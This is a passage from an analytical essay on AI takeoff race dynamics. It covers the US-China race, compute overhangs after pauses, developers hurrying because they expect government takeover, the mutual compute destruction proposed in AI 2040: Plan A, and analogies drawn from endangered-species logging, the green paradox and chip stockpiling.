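With a single developer and no foreign rival, Gan's contest term disappears. The hurdle falls to 0.25 percent, the same as under a common rule, and the project would choose a 69-month takeoff if it cared about future value as much as Gan's developers do. Merging the developers makes a faster takeoff possible, since the merged project would need 12.5 months if it kept half its compute in research, but it also removes their domestic reason to hurry.

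A foreign state project brings that reason back. Gan built the model for companies within one country, but the same formula can roughly describe a race between two equal countries. If the prize is still worth three times each side's other stake, the hurdle is 5 percent and takeoff lasts 27.7 months, longer than in the domestic race. If both governments cared only about winning, the hurdle would rise to 8 percent and takeoff would last about 19 months, almost the same as with three companies.

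The race could be even faster if a month's lead mattered more to governments than to companies. A company that develops superintelligence second can still win customers back, while a government may fear that a rival with superintelligence would never let it catch up. If that fear led the merged American project to put 95 percent of its compute into research, takeoff would last 9.8 months.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to expect governments to race even when they understand the danger. If a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally no matter who caused it, the harm cancels out when each side compares racing with waiting, and only the fear of coming second remains. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

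The danger from racing cancels out only if one side's restraint leaves the total danger unchanged. In Gan's model, restraint reduces it, although the side that slows down gets only part of the benefit. Supporters of racing treat the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that they overestimate the gains from winning, and that racing also makes the opponent more likely to race, so a country that races may help create the threat it is responding to.

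### Speeding up now to slow down later

A faster American project could still lead to a slower final stretch. Forethought sets out the argument that a larger lead would put the United States under less pressure and let it pause for longer when AI becomes most dangerous. Suppose China is on the same 18-month path but six months behind. If a merger brings the American finish forward from month 18 to month 12.5, the lead grows from 6 months to 11.5. The project could spend most of those months on the second half of the capability scale, which would otherwise take it 2.3 months.

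Forethought expects that an American merger could prompt China to centralise its own developers, perhaps more quickly and efficiently than the United States. If China got the same 5.5-month gain, the American lead would return to six months and both countries would finish takeoff 5.5 months earlier. Besides stealing more, China might try to slow the United States by blockading Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of chips. A blockade would lengthen takeoff but add the risk of war.

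Domestic politics could prevent the pause even if the lead grew. A government that justified a merger by the need to beat China would find it hard to stop the project just as it was about to win. Debates over regulation have already shown the strength of this argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how supporters of a proposal in Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years warned that the United States would lose the race without it. The House passed the ban in May 2025, but it did not become law.

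Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would intensify the race between the United States and China, although it is very uncertain. That guess might be wrong if China lacked the compute to respond, or if the American merger went unusually well. Either would give the United States a larger lead, but the lead would help only if the government was willing to use it for safety. Officials who want a centralised project in order to win the race have little reason to promise that in advance.

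### How much of the lead could the United States spend?

A domestic safety rule raises the same problem, because it slows American companies but not Chinese ones. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can control the pace of AI development.

The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that the United States led in raw capability by four to eight months. It also estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped entirely, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America. If the current lead is six months, this means China on its own would advance at about half its current speed.

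On these figures, a domestic rule could slow takeoff by about a year before China caught up. The compute shares described earlier would stay within that limit, since they add ten months to an 18-month takeoff. Gan's common rule with a maximum delay of 12 months, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent, would also stay within it. A 69-month takeoff would not, unless China slowed down too. The AI Futures Project also expects domestic pacing to gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

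Because of this dependence, the group argues, slowing American companies would also slow China. American companies are still far from secure against a determined state, so if they race to superhuman AI before that changes, China could obtain it almost immediately. The group thinks the United States could even end up with a larger lead if its companies slowed capability research and hurried to improve their security.

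This argument is plausible while China depends heavily on American work, but the estimates behind it are judgements, and the group published no calculation for the one-year figure. China's dependence could also fall quickly during takeoff. Once China has its own Automated Coder, its AI systems could make many of the discoveries that its companies now copy. Slowing American AI progress would then slow China much less, and the United States might notice the change only after losing most of its lead.

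Abiri doubts that any lead lasts. The gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, according to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*. These figures show how fast a lead can shrink without any American slowdown, but they compare test scores from an earlier generation of models, so they do not contradict a lead of several months in 2026. Abiri uses them to argue against giving up safety rules for speed, because the advantage gained may disappear within months.

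The same short lead also makes it risky to start pacing early. The AI Futures Project accepts that slowing down before the Automated Coder could leave the United States with less room to slow down later, although better security might make up for the loss. It adds that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, and that China might adopt similar limits because it also wants to avoid a catastrophe. The option of speeding up again protects the lead only if American officials can measure Chinese progress, which a secretive Chinese state project would make difficult.

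### What happens in simulated races

No two countries have yet raced through an AI takeoff, so researchers have used games to explore how people might behave. In *Intelligence Rising*, players represent governments such as those of the United States and China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 of these games over four years. It reports that races tended to destabilise the simulated world and that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity repeatedly affected who was ahead, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

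Two games of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise had opposite results. In one, a competent American government that feared catastrophe led an international pause, and the human players won easily. In the other, the Chinese government was competent and feared catastrophe, while the American government and companies behaved as the organisers expected them to in reality. China failed to get a pause, and the AI systems won. China had less compute and international influence, and little to offer an American side that was ahead and unwilling to slow down. It also had little time to act, because the game began only about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively.

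These results fit the view that the leading country has the most power to calm a race. However, there were only two games, and their organisers decided in advance which government would be worried. The evidence from *Intelligence Rising* is broader but comes from facilitators' impressions, without a comparison group. In both exercises, the designers also chose how quickly AI would improve and which disasters could happen. Players don't risk their country or their lives when they gamble, and they know the game will end in a few hours. The games therefore can't show how likely a real government would be to make a particular move, but they are useful for finding moves that a simple model leaves out, such as a missile strike on data centres that suddenly makes Taiwan's new chips far more important.

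## Would a slowdown only make the later takeoff faster?

A country that uses its lead to pause research eventually has to restart, and by then its developers own far more chips than when they stopped. Unused capacity that builds up during a slowdown and speeds progress afterwards is called an overhang. Because of it, a government that wanted a gentler takeoff could get a later but more abrupt one.

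Chips are the easiest form of overhang to measure. A developer can use them to serve customers during a pause and move them to research the day it ends. Ideas can also accumulate if researchers keep finding better methods that a rule forbids them to use. Developers can store training data too, for example by having existing models write and grade solutions for a future model to learn from. Stored data probably matters least late in takeoff, when newer models could write better data than the models available during the pause.

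### Two twelve-month pauses

In the takeoff model, a pause stops research while compute keeps doubling every six months. Gan gives an exact formula for the new arrival dates, but the earlier working formula is enough for a pause at the start. Twelve months of growth quadruples a developer's compute. The square root of four is 2, so research restarts at twice the pace it would have started at without the pause, and M is 2. Dividing 1.828 by 2 gives 0.914, so takeoff ends 12 × log₂(1.914) = 11.2 months after research restarts. Adding the 12-month pause puts the end of takeoff at month 23.2, only 5.2 months later than without the pause.

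Now suppose the pause begins at month 15, when capability is almost halfway up the scale. By then the developer has accumulated 2^(15/12) − 1, or 1.378, of the 1.828 units of research effort that takeoff requires. Research restarts at month 27, when the compute term in Gan's equation has grown to 2^(27/12), or 4.757, times its starting value. The remaining 0.450 units then take 12 × log₂(1 + 0.450/4.757), or 1.6 months, compared with three months without the pause. Takeoff ends at month 28.6, a delay of 10.6 months.

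The late pause delays the end of takeoff by more because there is less research left for the extra chips to speed up. But those chips speed up the part when capability was already rising fastest.

If the government also freezes the developer's chip supply during the first pause, no overhang builds up. The developer restarts with the compute it had when the pause began, and takeoff lasts its usual 18 months and ends at month 30, a year late. A partial limit on chips gives a result in between.

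| Twelve-month pause | End of takeoff (month) | Time after the restart (months) | Pace at the finish, compared with no pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, normal chip growth | 23.2 | 11.2 | 1.35 times |
| At month 15, normal chip growth | 28.6 | 1.6 | 1.84 times |
| At the start, compute only doubles during the pause | 26.4 | 14.4 | 1.15 times |
| At the start, no new chips during the pause | 30.0 | 18.0 | The same |

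The size of the overhang depends on how fast compute grows. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, well below the fourfold growth in Gan's model. If compute grows 2.2-fold a year throughout and the baseline takeoff is still 18 months, a year's pause at the start shortens the takeoff to 13.2 months and delays its end by 7.2 months. Growth may also slow without intervention. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time needed to build new capacity.

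Unused ideas could make the overhang larger. At the historical rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, a year of better methods has about the same effect as having 2.8 times as many chips. If researchers found a full year of such improvements during the first pause and used them all at the restart, takeoff would last about 7.5 months, and the pause would have delayed its end by only 1.5 months. This is a rough upper estimate of the effect, because it assumes the pause did not slow the search for ideas at all. Still, a ban on training runs might achieve this little if research into new methods carried on.

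### More months, but faster ones

A pause can postpone the end of takeoff while making its fastest part faster. After the pause at the start, the second half of the capability scale takes 2.1 months instead of 2.9. The pause adds 5.2 months in total for laws, safety research or talks with China, but it leaves less time near the end, when some people worry that nobody will be able to follow events.

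A cap on research creates the same problem when it ends. The second half of takeoff takes 3.7 months under the AI Futures Project's compute shares. If the government lifts the cap at the halfway point and developers return to using 50 percent of their compute for research, the second half takes only 1.8 months, because they reach it later and with more chips. Takeoff still lasts 26 months in total, so the policy would look successful if judged only by that length.

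Those who think slowdowns backfire also argue that a pause uses up political support while models are still fairly weak, then releases several well-supplied developers at once. Safety researchers might then have to study a new generation of models every few weeks, and a mistake could spread before anyone noticed.

How much a faster takeoff matters depends on whether speed itself is dangerous. Gan assumes that the danger comes partly from the time a dangerous model is in use, and partly from each step to a stronger model, however quickly developers take it. On these assumptions, a fast restart has an advantage because each dangerous model is in use for less time. Even if nobody learned anything about safety, a year's pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points from a baseline of 75 percent. A year's pause that began after month 12.8 would raise the chance,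 because a model that was already dangerous would stay in use throughout the pause.

Gan acknowledges that this result could reverse if doubling the speed would more than double the danger. That seems quite likely near the end of takeoff, when human overseers would have to approve changes faster than they could understand them. The overhang objection is strongest in that period, though nobody has measured how danger varies with speed.

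### What a pause could buy

The main reply is that safety knowledge grows during a pause. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent if developers move chips from capability research to safety research for the first year and then follow their original path. In a similar case, the pause starts at month 1.5 and developers restart with their full research share, using the extra chips to go faster. The chance of catastrophe is then 20 percent, so most of the benefit remains despite the overhang.

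These figures depend largely on an assumption about how productive safety research is. Gan set that productivity so that a year's pause without chip growth would reduce the risk to 40 percent, based on a judgement by the AI Futures Project. If safety researchers learn much less in a year than this assumes, the benefit shrinks and the overhang matters more.

The best time for a pause also depends on how safety research works. In Gan's standard case, pausing at the very beginning is best because knowledge gained then protects every later model. The AI Futures Project values late months most. Gan can partly reproduce that preference by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive over takeoff and that half of early knowledge becomes useless for later models. The best start for a year-long pause then moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the final risk by only about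 three points more than pausing immediately.

A government can also prevent the jump by releasing the extra chips gradually. After a year's pause a developer has four times the compute, so it can repeat its original path with 12.5 percent of its chips instead of 50 percent. If a rule limited research to that share at every restart, the final stretch after the late pause would take the usual three months instead of 1.6, and takeoff would finish a full year late. The other chips could serve customers or support safety research. A smaller share would make the final stretch slower than it would have been with no pause.

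Gradual release only works if somebody can still enforce it when the pause ends. A law that expires on a fixed date doesn't give anyone that power, and neither does an agreement that collapses.

Limiting chip growth avoids this dependence, since developers cannot misuse chips that nobody has made. But the limit has to cover manufacturing as well as purchases. If factories kept running, developers could buy a year's worth of stockpiled chips when the freeze ended, or the chips could go to foreign rivals in the meantime. A freeze would also leave fewer chips for customers and for safety research, which the pause is supposed to make time for.

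### Overhangs in other technologies

If overhangs were common, other technologies should show them. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology to help forecast AI, looked for technologies whose progress had stalled and then rapidly caught up with its old trend. The resulting post, *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, found none.

This is mild evidence against the idea that progress automatically makes up for lost time. Engineers in most fields learn by building and selling things, so an interruption usually also stops the improvements that would have contributed to a later jump. AI may be an exception because its most important input, the supply of chips, could keep growing during a pause on research. Developers could still earn money from existing models and spend it on chips, then switch those chips to research within days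 of the pause ending. Few governments have stopped work on a technology while its inputs multiplied, so there are hardly any close historical tests.

### AI 2040: Plan A

Overhang is a much larger problem for a slowdown that lasts years. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Developers must publish their research, and governments hold back software progress while compute continues to grow. AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035. The two countries then pause until 2040, and can wait longer if alignment remains unsolved. *Plan A* puts the chance of something like this happening at 5 to 20 percent.

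Growing compute lets developers make models more capable without switching to designs that are harder to understand. But it would also make a takeoff faster if the agreement broke down, and Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares it to fuel piled up inside a city that is trying to keep out a fire. The paper estimates that total compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes rapid self-improvement about five times as fast. Together, these estimates imply that the same progress after a breakdown would go about 25 times as fast in 2033 as with 2030's compute, and about 600 times as fast in 2040. A year of progress would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

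Gan's square-root assumption gives less extreme results. A hundred times as much compute would shorten an 18-month takeoff to 2.9 months, and ten thousand times as much would shorten it to about ten days. Trammell's limits on parallel research could make both takeoffs longer. But even 2.9 months would leave governments little time to repair a broken agreement.

The agreement would also leave many more organisations able to attempt a takeoff, because each would have access to the published research, including methods regulators had judged too dangerous to use. A country that cheated could use all the banned methods at once, and a country that feared another was about to do so would have a reason to cheat first.

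Plan A's remedy is mutually assured compute destruction. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview, Kokotajlo explains that each country would be able to disable or destroy the data centres the other had built since the agreement. Each country's new chips might need regular codes from the other to keep working. The countries could also build their new data centres abroad, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Destroying them there would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at Virginia. The aim is to return both countries to roughly the compute they had before the agreement, so that a renewed race would go no faster than the one they had avoided.

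Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat to destroy a cheat's data centres, because they would lose their own in return. Fear of retaliation stops a country from launching a nuclear attack, but here it would discourage a country from punishing the cheat. Destruction would also have to be fast, since a few days' delay might be enough for the cheat to finish or to copy its models elsewhere. It would have to include chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, and by the late 2030s these might make up most of the economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because destruction would reduce its compute from about half of America's to a tenth.

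Forethought tentatively prefers to start by limiting chips and letting software improve slowly, because adding chips later is easier than persuading anyone to destroy valuable ones. But better software can leak to secret projects, while data centres are hard to hide or steal. Whether Plan A's overhang is acceptable also depends on how dangerous the alternative is. If an ordinary takeoff would almost certainly kill everyone, little is lost if a failed agreement makes takeoff faster. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent a rapid takeoff, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to avert.

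An overhang can weaken an agreement even while both sides obey it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind the leader. If both countries pause and the follower immediately resumes in secret, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7, because its stock of chips has grown. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating faster each year. In Gan's example, adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8, still far short of Plan A's five-year pause. These dates depend on invented values for what each country gains and loses, so the shrinking time to respond is the more useful result.

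The AI Futures Project considers compute destruction less important for domestic pacing, which would last only a year or so. In Gan's model, one year of growth would double the pace at the restart, while five years at the same rate would multiply it by 32. A national government can also keep a cap on its own companies after a pause, whereas two rival governments whose agreement has failed have no common authority to keep one in place.

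### Using up the room early

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue, conversely, that faster algorithmic progress now would leave less room for a sudden jump later. Their *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that improvements made after the main training run add perhaps a threefold gain each year, on top of the gains from better training methods. If developers used good methods as soon as they could, fewer unused methods would be left when chips became abundant.

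The takeoff formula shows how this could work. Suppose better algorithms brought the Automated Coder forward by a year without bringing any chips forward. Takeoff would begin with a quarter of the compute, M would be 0.5, and takeoff would last 26.6 months instead of 18. The second half would take 3.6 months instead of 2.9. Takeoff would start a year earlier but end only 3.4 months earlier.

OpenAI used a similar argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which favoured an early start partly because a smaller compute overhang would make takeoff slower. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to move fast, and it fails if the company also accelerates chip production. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip manufacturing. An early start also gives up a year of preparation before takeoff.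 The extra months during takeoff make up for the lost year only if people learn more from working with the Automated Coder than they would have learned in that year.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He finds that, for people alive today, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Gan notes that Bostrom lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. In the forum version of the paper, Bostrom warns that the analysis leaves out the separate aim of minimising existential risk, which could favour a longer wait.

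A brief pause creates little overhang even if it comes late. In Gan's equation, pausing research for three months from month 15 would delay the end of takeoff by 2.6 months, because the rest of takeoff would then take 2.6 months instead of three.

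## Do developers speed up when they expect the state to step in?

The pauses and caps discussed so far began without warning. Real laws take months or years to pass, and developers that expect officials to limit or take over their research can hurry in the meantime. This anticipation effect could cancel much of a slowdown before it begins.

Suppose a rule imposing the AI Futures Project's compute shares takes effect one year into takeoff and cuts the effective research share from 50 to 10 percent. If developers carry on as usual until then, takeoff lasts 23.3 months instead of 18. If they move all their customers' compute into research for that first year, takeoff lasts 19.1 months, so the rule adds about one month instead of five. Few developers could stop serving customers for a year. But if they raised the research share only to 70 percent, takeoff would last 21.4 months, which still cancels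 more than a third of the delay.

Fear of a government takeover might give a company a stronger reason to hurry than fear of a cap, because it could lose the whole project in a takeover, while a cap would only slow it down.

### When delay could cost the whole project

In Gan's model, a developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger by at least a certain amount, the hurdle. For three racing developers, the hurdle is 8.3 percent. The model does not include a government that might seize a project, but adding one takes only a single step.

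Suppose that in each month before a developer finishes takeoff, the state takes its project with probability m and pays nothing. Projects that are already finished are safe. The chance that the developer still owns its project after T months is then about e^(−mT). Gan already multiplies the developer's payoff by e^(−rT), where r is the monthly discount rate, because money is worth less the later it arrives. Multiplying the two gives e^(−(r + m)T), so the threat of takeover acts exactly like a higher discount rate. The hurdle becomes:

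hurdle = N × (r + m) + κ × (N − 1) × π

The number of developers, N, multiplies m for the same reason it multiplies r. A developer that hurries gets the full benefit of protecting its own project but bears only one Nth of the danger its speed creates.

With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 percent and a 1 percent monthly chance of takeover, the first term is 3 × 1.25, or 3.75 percent. The contest for the prize still adds 7.5 percent, so the hurdle rises from 8.3 to 11.3 percent. Gan finds that a hurdle of 10.6 percent, which four competing developers would face, is enough to push the research share to its ceiling of 95 percent, so the threat of takeover would push it there too. Takeoff would last 14.6 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75 to 81 percent.

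A much smaller threat would be enough to produce the same rush.

| Monthly chance of takeover | Chance over 18 months | Hurdle | Research share | Length of takeoff (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8.6% | 59% | 17.1 |
| 0.23% | 4% | 8.9% | 75% | 15.8 |
| 0.34% | 6% | 9.3% | 95% | 14.6 |
| 1% | 16% | 11.3% | 95% | 14.6 |

This sensitivity is partly an artifact of Gan's baseline. The safety gained from an extra month of delay is 8.3 percent when developers spend half their compute on research, and it rises only to about 9.2 percent at the ceiling. A small additional reason to hurry is therefore enough to push them to the ceiling. The model also leaves out revenue from customers, which would make a real company more reluctant to go that far. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, which the ceiling limits to about three and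 a half months.

A common rule would end the race between developers but not their fear of a state takeover. If they chose a joint pace while facing a 1 percent monthly chance of takeover, their hurdle rate would be 1.25 percent instead of 0.25 percent. They would choose a takeoff lasting 37 to 55 months, compared with 69 months if they felt secure.

### Which threats make developers hurry

Compensation weakens the effect. If owners expect the state to pay a fraction c of what the project is worth at the time, m in the formula becomes (1 − c) × m. With a 1 percent monthly chance of takeover and 80 percent compensation, the research share is about 71 percent and takeoff lasts 16.1 months. Full compensation removes the effect, but with half compensation developers still reach the ceiling. If the price depends on how capable the company's models are on the day of the takeover, the company still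 gains from having a stronger model by then.

The result is different if officials react to capability instead of acting at random. If each step up in capability carries a fixed chance of state takeover, the total chance is the same at any speed, so m disappears from the hurdle. The developer can then protect itself only by hiding what its models can do or by stopping just below the level that would alarm officials. Hiding its progress from rivals too would weaken any pacing between companies. Fudenberg and Koh found that such pacing depends on rivals seeing each other's models soon enough.

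Officials might also ignore AI until it reaches the halfway point of the capability scale, and then have a 1 percent chance of stepping in each month. This would have little effect, because only about a tenth of the time saved by extra research compute comes from the second half of the scale. The hurdle would rise by 0.3 percentage points, and takeoff would last about 17.1 months.

The threat of a government takeover could slow developers down if recklessness made a takeover more likely. Devoting one more percentage point of compute to research shortens an 18-month takeoff by 0.11 months, or about 0.6 percent. If the same change raises the monthly chance of a takeover from 1 percent to 1.01 percent, a relative increase of 1 percent, the added risk outweighs the time saved, and hurrying makes the developer more likely to lose its project. Officials therefore would not have to judge recklessness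 very precisely, but developers would have to believe that officials could detect it.

A fixed date for a state takeover causes a rush only if developers can finish before it. If the state plans to take over in month 16, a developer that would have finished in month 18 can finish in time by raising its research share to 72 percent. If the date is month 12, the developer cannot finish in time even with a 95 percent share, so it has little reason to hurry and investors have little reason to buy it more chips. A cap with a fixed start date still gives the developer a reason to hurry, because it keeps whatever progress it makes before the cap begins.

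Developers may also expect the state to pick a winner, as the president does in AI 2027. A company that foresaw this would care more about being ahead when the state chose. In Gan's model, doubling the contest's sensitivity to who arrives first also raises the research share to 95 percent, even without any threat to the leader.

### A finishing line before the end of takeoff

The derivation assumes that a finished project is safe from the state, but success could make a company a more tempting target. Bostrom expects AI companies to be more exposed to government intervention than arms makers if they earn enormous profits or become central to national security. They would employ few people for their size, and the public might blame them for job losses. If the government would seize the finished system, a developer would gain from hurrying only what it could earn before the seizure.

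Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests a different end point for the race, when governments could no longer restrain AI even if they wanted to. *The Closing Window* examines which developments could bring that about. It starts from a plan in which states ban training runs above a certain size, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would let people train dangerous models with less compute.

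Several developments could make that plan unworkable. Chips could spread to places inspectors can't find. Better algorithms could bring dangerous models within reach of small clusters, and Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Societies could also come to depend on AI, and AI companies could become powerful enough to block new limits.

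The most relevant thing a hurried developer could do is train a dangerous model. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte. Once a dangerous model exists, nobody can prove to a rival state that every copy is gone, so governments would have to monitor small clusters as well as large ones. Barnett classes a model as catastrophically dangerous even if it can only give substantial help in building a more harmful successor.

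On that definition, the finishing line could come well before takeoff ends, perhaps near the Automated Coder. A developer trying to escape restraint would then hurry before takeoff, so takeoff would start earlier. If the line is instead at the halfway point of the capability scale, a developer with a 95 percent research share can reach it in 12.1 months instead of 15.1. Racing would then be worthwhile if the state planned to take over in month 13, although the developer could not complete the whole takeoff by then.

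Barnett does not claim that any company is trying to do this, and there are good reasons to doubt that one would. The paper is about whether governments can restrain AI in general. A company that crosses the line still has offices and data centres on some government's territory, and that government can seize them. Releasing the weights could put the model beyond anyone's control, but it would also give the model to the company's competitors. This might appeal to someone who wants above all for the technology to survive, but it is unlikely to appeal to an owner who wants to keep the profits.

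Barnett sees no clear point of no return and thinks people may recognise one only after passing it, so a developer could not be sure when it had passed that point. Barnett recommends that governments start early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places and developing ways to monitor data centres. These steps would also make the point of no return harder to reach, so developers would gain less by racing towards it.

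### Trees cut before the woodpeckers came

The closest well-studied parallel to a developer that finishes early to avoid government intervention comes from landowners in North Carolina. The Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to damage a protected species' habitat, but in practice it limited logging only once an animal lived on the land. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and a single colony could cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in timber they could no longer cut. An owner could legally avoid the restriction by felling the trees before any birds arrived.

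Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether owners did this. They used government surveys of 1,199 forest plots from 1984 and 1990, and counted the woodpecker colonies near each one. Birds were more likely to settle on a plot with many colonies nearby, so its owner faced a greater risk of regulation. The comparison accounted for tree age and type, land quality and timber value.

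Owners close to many colonies were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger. The predicted chance that a 50-year-old stand of pines would be harvested over the six years was 44.1 percent with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9 percent with 171. Trees were 2.5 to 3.3 years younger at harvest in areas with many colonies than in areas with few. Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a few owners made large changes than that everyone made small ones. For example, the average would fall by three years if a tenth of owners cut their trees after 40 years instead of 70.

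They estimate that the early cutting removed enough forest for 25 to 76 colonies. They could not tell whether the Act did more harm than good to the woodpecker overall, because it also protected trees where birds already lived. *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (Zhang 2004) also found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their trees, and to clear the whole stand when they did.

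A follow-up working paper, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2004), expresses the owner's decision as an equation. It adds the chance of regulation to the discount rate, just as the takeoff hurdle adds m to r. In the model, that chance can also grow as the trees age, because the birds prefer old trees, and this makes early cutting still more attractive. If officials react to capability, a developer has a similar reason to stop at a weaker model and sell that.

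The same working paper found little sign of early cutting in data from the 1990s. By then the government had drafted guidelines that halved the area of old forest an owner had to keep for each colony. From 1995 it also offered "Safe Harbor" agreements, under which owners protected the birds they already had in return for a promise of no further restrictions. The timing fits the theory that owners rush less when the threat of restrictions is smaller, but it does not prove that the new policies caused the change.

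Some owners secretly killed protected animals, a practice that Lueck and Michael report was common enough to have a slogan, "shoot, shovel, and shut up". The law gave these owners a reason to destroy the evidence that would trigger it, and a takeover rule based on visible capability might do the same for an AI developer.

The woodpecker case resembles a research race in that the owner can escape a rule by finishing first. But an owner can cut down a stand of trees in days, while a developer would need more than a year of research that could still fail. The owners also had no rivals trying to finish before them. Their chance of cutting rose moderately, by about seven percentage points.

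People may respond far more strongly to an announced rule if they can quickly finish what it would restrict. In early 1999, after North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual area within a few months. An AI developer could not complete a takeoff that quickly, but it could start a large training run before a ban on new runs took effect.

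### Oil, coal, trucks and chips

Economists call a related problem in climate policy the "green paradox". A company that owns oil expects to sell less of it after a future climate law takes effect, so it sells more now. The price falls, customers burn more, and a law meant to reduce emissions raises them at first.

Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, looked for this effect in the oil market. In 2009 and 2010, people could bet on whether the Waxman-Markey bill, a plan to cap American emissions, would become law. Norman and Schlenker compared the daily odds with the prices of oil futures. When the odds rose, the prices fell, especially for contracts with distant delivery dates. The largest changes in the odds came from committee negotiations scheduled in advance, so daily oil prices are unlikely to have been influencing the politics.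 Norman and Schlenker estimate that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2 percent.

The same bill may have affected coal. Lemoine (2017), in *Green Expectations*, found that prices for future coal deliveries rose when the Senate's effort collapsed in April 2010, and estimates that the debate may already have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide to emissions by then, although the bill never became law.

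Expectations do not always lead to action, however. In *Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012) studied the Acid Rain Program, an American limit on sulphur dioxide that became law in November 1990 but did not bind power plants until 1995. They report in a VoxEU summary that coal prices fell by about 9 percent after the announcement, as the theory predicts. But as a group, the plants due to come under the limit did not burn more coal than plants that were already regulated. Only those that bought much of their coal on the open market, rather than through long contracts, increased their use. The coal bought by the group as a whole became cleaner, whereas the theory predicts that it would become dirtier.

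Di Maria and colleagues conclude that market conditions and other regulations stopped the paradox from appearing. Most plants were already running near capacity and could not easily sell more electricity. An AI developer has more room to respond, because it can move chips from customers to research within days. But moving all of them would increase its pace only 1.4-fold, and it would need more chips to go any faster.

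The oil case also differs from AI research because the stock of oil is limited. When owners sell more oil before a rule begins, they have less to sell afterwards, so later consumption is lower. Research results are not used up, and progress that a developer rushes to make before a rule begins still makes the next step easier afterwards. Rushed AI research could therefore do more lasting damage to a slowdown than rushed oil sales do to climate policy.

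Heavy-truck buyers are a simple example of people acting early because they expect a regulation. American emission standards for new heavy trucks became stricter in 2007, and the engines that met them cost more. In *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (2018), Katherine Rittenhouse and Matthew Zaragoza-Watkins used monthly sales data to show that buyers rushed to order trucks just before the change, and that sales then slumped by a similar amount. American sales of the heaviest trucks fell from about 284,000 in 2006 to about 151,000 in 2007, partly because of a weak freight market. These buyers mostly changed the date of a purchase they would have made anyway.

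Chinese technology companies have made similar purchases of AI chips. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new American export controls. About $1 billion of the chips were due that year and the rest in 2024. In October the United States banned the sale of those models to China, which put the 2024 deliveries in doubt. According to The Information, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent then ordered at least $16 billion worth of a permitted model, the H20, in the first three months of 2025, and the United States restricted that chip too in April.

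Companies stockpile chips for the same reason that truck buyers hurry, but chips can affect the pace of research long after they are delivered. A developer that received six months' worth of growth early would have twice the compute, which would raise its pace by 41 percent until the others caught up. The extra chips might otherwise have gone to another company, because chip makers cannot quickly increase production. Export controls threaten the supply of chips rather than the ownership of a project, so stockpiling doesn't show that a company would hurry its research to escape a takeover. Barnett warns that governments could also secretly stockpile chips before an international ban so that they could keep unmonitored AI afterwards.

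### What AI companies have said and done

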